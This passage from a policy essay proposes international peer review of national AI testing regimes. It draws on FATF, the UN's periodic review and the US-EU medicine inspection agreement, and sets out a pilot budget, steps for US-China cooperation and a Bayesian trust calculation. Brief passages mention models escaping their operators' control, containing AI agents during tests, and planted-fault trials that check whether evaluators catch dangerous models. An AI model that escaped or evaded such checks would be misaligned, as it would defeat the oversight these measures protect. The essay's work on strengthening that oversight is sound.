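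### Would intrusive checks drive states away?

Governments may object that private interviews, short notice and whistleblower channels treat them as suspects, and they can decline a voluntary review. McMahon and Johnson think many developing countries would very likely not have supported the Universal Periodic Review if it had carried penalties. They report that, as of 2016, no government had refused to be reviewed, partly because refusing suggested that a state had something to hide and could harm its aid and trade.

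The record of the UN process shows only that states will put up with a mild review, a discussion in Geneva with no inspection of files and no surprise requests. Even so, the United States did not attend its own review in November 2025. Intrusive checks can hardly explain that absence, so an AI review programme could leave them out and still lose the country with the most important AI developers.

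The Isle of Man accepted a much more intrusive review, including a two-week visit and assessors who choose whom to question. It had little choice, because FATF can also scrutinise and list places that refuse to take part. Comparing the two programmes suggests that whether a state takes part depends more on what it would lose by refusing than on how comfortable the review is. This is weak evidence, because the programmes differ in many other ways and nobody seems to have offered states the same review with and without intrusive checks.

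An AI programme can admit states that refuse some checks. It should put samples drawn by reviewers and private interviews first, because they need not reveal more secrets than samples and interviews arranged by the host. A state could refuse a whistleblower channel or short-notice requests, such as one for three files by noon, and still be reviewed. The public report would then name the refused checks and mark any rating that depended on them as "not established". Other governments could decide how much to rely on that state's regime.

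## A programme for allies and a programme for rivals

Allied governments could let each other's experts read their test records and then rely on each other's results. Rival governments that spy on each other could not, but each might still want to know whether the other's testers would notice a dangerous model. A single set of rules would give either rivals too much access or allies too little information. Two programmes would be better, and governments could start both without founding a new international organisation.

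### Three proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, against international standards for overseeing civilian AI. Other states would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling those states specialised chips. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, says it is partly modelled on ICAO. The approach suits peer review because a body that certifies governments needs to see fewer of the developers' secrets than one that certifies AI models.

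An import ban would work badly against the United States, which makes the best models, because a state that refused American AI would mainly hurt its own companies, and Washington would know it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer. Many states that are not full members of FATF adopt its standards anyway because they think it is in their interest, and states already ban flights from countries with poor aviation oversight. Such bans worked on Thailand, and similar pressure might discipline a small AI producer, but it would probably do little to the United States.

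Ho and colleagues survey four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a body that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. The standards body is the closest to peer review. Its main problem is that international standards usually take years, while AI changes in months. Ho and colleagues suggest that it work with faster expert groups, and that a few leading or like-minded states deal with urgent risks first. They admit that this smaller group may find it harder to bring in other countries later. For example, China is unlikely to regard a standard written by ten American allies as neutral.

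In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that an International AI Agency grow out of the existing network of national institutes. It would begin with evaluations and move on to monitoring states and inspecting data centres. Only states with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. This restriction would provide strong leverage because many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies.

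Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less compelling if frontier models stopped needing enormous amounts of computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous ability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and chip controls would no longer stop many groups from developing it. The controls might still cover the newest models, which have kept using more computing power. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

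Belfield expects that these institutions may take years or decades to build. The European Union and the United States found a quicker way to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, using a joint committee on which each side has one vote.

### How medicine regulators learned to rely on each other

Drug inspectors check that factories keep equipment clean, test their materials and investigate defects. European and American inspectors sometimes visited the same well-run factory in the same year, so in 1998 the two sides agreed to accept each other's inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to judge the inspectorates of 15 EU countries. Nearly three months into the transition period, it still had no comprehensive plan for doing so, according to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors. Later that year, GAO reported that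 the FDA expected to need about $10 million for the transition and the first year of operation, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff. The two sides never fully carried out the drug inspection part of the agreement.

They tried again in 2014, when the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits, a form of peer review in which inspectors from two European countries assess the inspectorate of a third. The FDA's staff first watched British and Norwegian auditors assess Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

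The auditors checked 78 indicators and accompanied the local inspectors to a factory. The FDA then made its own assessment from a package of documents. *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), the agreement published in the Official Journal of the European Union, required the package to include the audit report, four inspection reports, the inspectors' training files, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the country's factories. The FDA set up two assessment teams and allowed 70 days for each country from the day it had the translations. The EU assessed the FDA by auditing it and comparing the two sides' laws.

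Each side checked whether the other had legal powers, qualified inspectors, enough resources, controls on conflicts of interest and the means to act on a bad finding, but did not require identical procedures.

Inspection reports contain trade secrets, and since 2012 American law has let the FDA share some of these secrets with foreign governments without asking the companies. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government can protect the secrets, then obtain its written promise to do so. The FDA has done both for every EU country, according to its *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

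Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight countries. The agreement set dates for assessing the other 20, and it would have lapsed if the FDA had received their documents on time but not finished by 15 July 2019. The FDA met every date and approved the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). This was about five years after the first audit that the Americans observed. The FDA did not finish assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines until May 2026.

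All 28 countries passed. Some may have had to correct faults first, since the package included any corrective measures. But there was also pressure to approve every country. European importers could stop retesting American medicines only after the FDA had recognised all the EU countries, so American exporters stood to gain if they all passed. An AI programme should let each recognition take effect separately, so that no benefit depends on the weakest regime passing.

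### Fewer inspections, but little evidence about safety

By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). The Europeans had also inspected factories 29 times at the Americans' request, and the Americans 14 times at the Europeans' request. In the year to September 2025 the FDA relied on foreign regulators for 368 routine inspections of factories in the EU and carried out 199 itself, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The 199 include visits to makers of medical devices, which the agreement does not cover, so the FDA relied on other regulators for a larger share of medicine inspections than these figures suggest.

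The saving has not been steady. *More FDA Inspections again* cites an industry survey in which FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023. The agreement would have covered about three-quarters of them. In the survey for 2025, from the European industry association EFPIA, foreign inspections were decreasing.

These figures measure how many visits regulators avoided, but not whether medicines became safer. Abdoo, who was an FDA official, acknowledged that the agency needed better measures, and noted that a committee of the US National Academies had found surprisingly little data on the results of such agreements anywhere. Participants in an AI programme should decide how to measure its success before it starts. They could count the serious flaws found in models after an ally has relied on a partner's tests.

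### What AI evaluators could copy

The most useful rule in the medicine agreement is that each side relies on the other's factual findings but makes its own decisions. If the same rule applied to AI, Japan could accept a British finding that a model solved 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and still ask for stronger safeguards than Britain did. Under the medicine agreement, either side can also refuse a report that contains serious inconsistencies, as long as it explains why. It can ask for a new inspection or, in exceptional cases, carry out its own.

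AI evaluators have more reason than drug inspectors to repeat each other's work. A second visit to a clean factory is often wasted, but two institutes testing the same model may find different flaws. If each independently misses 20 per cent of serious flaws, together they miss only 4 per cent. If the second institute relies on the first instead of testing, 20 per cent are missed. Real institutes share tools and blind spots, so a second test helps less than these figures suggest, but allies should still test twice for risks that could kill large numbers of people. Relying on another institute's results makes more sense for routine work, such as checking minor updates.

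### A pilot with three allies

Three members of the International Network could run a pilot. A planted-fault trial needs at least three institutes, and they could rotate the roles. The United States would be the most valuable member, but the pilot could start without it.

Ten outside experts spent six days on the IAEA's review of Japan, while the agency's nuclear security missions and MONEYVAL's visit to the Isle of Man were planned for about two weeks. On that basis, each pilot team could have eight members and stay for ten working days. Five would be independent experts: two security-cleared specialists in biological and chemical weapons, and one each in hacking, loss of control and computer security. The other three would be officials from other national evaluators, with experience of statistics, law and government decisions.

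| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Governments sign the terms, including who may read what; evaluator commits to its register of tests; another institute prepares the trial models |
| 3–4 | Reviewers read documents; evaluator takes a six-week planted-fault trial |
| 5 | Two-week visit; reviewers lock their ratings |
| 6–7 | Reviewers draft the report; the state corrects facts and marks secrets |
| 8 | Programme publishes the report with the government's reply |
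| 17 | Return visit |

The drafting period is much shorter than MONEYVAL's seven or eight months because the report covers one institute and the officials who use its results, instead of a whole financial sector. If a new review began every four months, the pilot would take about two years, including the return visits.

The budget for one review assumes a rate of $1,000 per working day, whoever does the work. Both the daily rate and the number of days are rough estimates.

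| Item | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers, 30 days each | 240 | $240,000 |
| Two programme staff for eight months | 320 | $320,000 |
| Preparing and marking 20 trial models | 200 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator's work on the trial | 120 | $120,000 |
| Evaluator's other preparation | 200 | $200,000 |
| Return visit, four people for 10 days each | 40 | $40,000 |
| Travel, computing and a secure room | – | $280,000 |
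| Total | 1,120 | $1,400,000 |

Three reviews would therefore cost about $4.2 million. This total is plausible, since the FDA's 1999 estimate works out at roughly $670,000 for each EU country, or about twice that at today's prices. The Isle of Man's spending suggests that the evaluator's preparation is the item most likely to overrun, although the island's preparations involved many more agencies and firms.

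### What the United States and China have agreed

After talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

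Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. He said a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI, would advance there. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

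An incident channel and an exchange of testing practices are useful, but they fall well short of peer review because neither lets one state check the other's work. The plan to discuss testing before release comes from one side's account of what it expected, so it is weak evidence of what China has accepted. Still, the plan gives officials a reason to meet and a subject on which they could start with fairly harmless steps.

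### Which steps rivals could take

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways cooperation between rivals could backfire. Safety research may make models more capable, and one side may benefit more than the other. Testing models for weapons knowledge can expose national secrets. A rival could also hide a back door in software the two sides build together. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation.

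Applied to the parts of a peer review, those dangers suggest an order in which rivals might proceed:

| Step | What the other side learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That something serious has happened | False alarms, or silence |
| Shared rules for logging tests and reporting uncertainty | How the other side keeps records | Very little |
| Cryptographic commitments to test plans | Almost nothing until someone opens them | Very little |
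| Planted-fault trials on public models | Scores | Malicious code; clues about weak spots |
| Visits to an evaluator | Staff, routines and buildings | Espionage |
| Methods for bringing out a model's full abilities | How to get more out of any model | Spread of dangerous skills |
| Weapons questions and unreleased models | Hazardous knowledge and trade secrets | Espionage and the spread of dangerous skills |

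The United States and China could take the first three steps almost immediately. They could also share lessons about containing AI agents during tests. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by mistake, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

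Planted-fault trials need a little more trust, but Chinese and American laboratories already take the OPCW's chemical tests. For AI, an institute that both sides accept could prepare the models. Each evaluator should run them on computers with no network connection, in case somebody has hidden malicious code in the files. The organisers should publish only overall scores.

Visits are much riskier, since a skilled visitor can learn a lot from who works in a building and how it is guarded. The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can make inspections safer. It allows states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the observed state may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. In an AI review, the host could supply the computer on which visitors read files, and the visitors could inspect it before use. Such visits should wait until several years of trials have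 gone well.

Rivals should not exchange weapons questions, working methods for defeating safeguards, or unreleased models. Hacking tests are a particular problem because both governments use hacking against each other, so improving one side's tests may also improve its attacks. It would be easier to begin with the risk of models escaping their operators' control, which neither government wants.

Even an excellent score would show only that a rival's testers are skilled. China's evaluators might find every planted flaw while the government exempts military models from testing, and the same could be true in the United States. Neither side should therefore treat a good score as a reason to rely on the other's tests.

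### Putting the evidence together

An ally has to turn the results of a review into a decision about how far to trust the regime. Suppose it begins with even odds that the regime's testing is sound. A document review that 95 per cent of sound regimes and 70 per cent of weak ones would pass raises the probability to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 per cent.

The regime then takes a trial with ten planted faults. A sound evaluator misses 2 per cent of such faults and a weak one misses 20 per cent, so their chances of finding all ten are 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If the evaluator finds all ten, the odds become

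(0.95 ÷ 0.70) × (0.98¹⁰ ÷ 0.80¹⁰) ≈ 10.3 to 1,

or about 91 per cent. The inputs are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent and that missing one fault does not make missing another more likely.

The trial provides most of the information. A rival that saw only the perfect score would put the probability at 88 per cent. An ally would also reach 88 per cent if every regime able to find all ten faults would also pass the document review. If the evaluator passed the document review but then missed one fault, the probability would drop to about 46 per cent, and with two misses to 6 per cent. Such large changes are a good reason to repeat the trial before making a final decision.

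The result also depends heavily on how well a weak regime could perform during the trial. A government competing in front of a rival might borrow its intelligence agency's best testers. If that cut a weak regime's miss rate to 5 per cent, a perfect score alone would raise the probability from 50 to 58 per cent, no more than the document review did. Limits on staff time therefore matter even more in a trial between rivals, but they are also harder to enforce.

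Whether 91 per cent is enough depends on what could go wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the testing is sound, *D* the cost of repeating a test and *H* the expected harm from relying on an unsound one. Assuming that a repeat test would prevent the harm, relying on the partner is cheaper if

(1 − *p*) × *H* < *D*.

At 91 per cent, this holds only if *H* is less than about 11 times *D*. A small update to a translation model might meet that condition, but a new model that might help somebody make a biological weapon would not, so the ally should still test that one itself. The 91 per cent also describes only the quality of the testing, not whether the partner's government would act on the results.

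### Deadlines, return visits and loss of recognition

The reviewed government should answer every recommendation within 30 days so that its reply can appear with the report. It should have 90 days to repair any weakness that could let a model escape or let someone steal the tests. The evaluator could have until the return visit to fix anything else within its control. A new legal power may take longer, but the government could promise to put a bill before parliament within a year.

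Four of the original reviewers would return within 12 months. They would check that the problems they found had been fixed, choose a few new files without notice, and ask what had happened to models released since the first visit. Under the medicine agreement, each European inspectorate is audited every five or six years, an interval far too long for AI. Recognition of an AI regime should expire after two years unless a new review renews it.

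A failed trial, a concealed incident, a missed 90-day deadline, or a new law that lets ministers rewrite test results should lead to an earlier decision. The medicine agreement has good rules for this. Either side can suspend its recognition of an inspectorate, but it must give reasons in writing and, if asked, promptly discuss how to fix the problems. A reassessment then covers only the problems that led to the suspension. For AI, an ally could also suspend recognition for only one type of risk, so that an institute with poor hacking tests could still share its results on biology.

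Under the medicine agreement, inspection reports from before a suspension normally remain valid. AI allies should be stricter, because an evaluator that fails a trial may have been missing flaws for months in models that people are still using. The evaluator's partners should retest those models, starting with the most capable.

Rivals have no recognition to withdraw, so their follow-up would be simpler. Each side could send a test message over the incident channel once a month, at an unannounced hour, and record how long the other took to answer. They could repeat the planted-fault trial every year with new models. If one side stopped taking part, the other should soon disregard its old scores.
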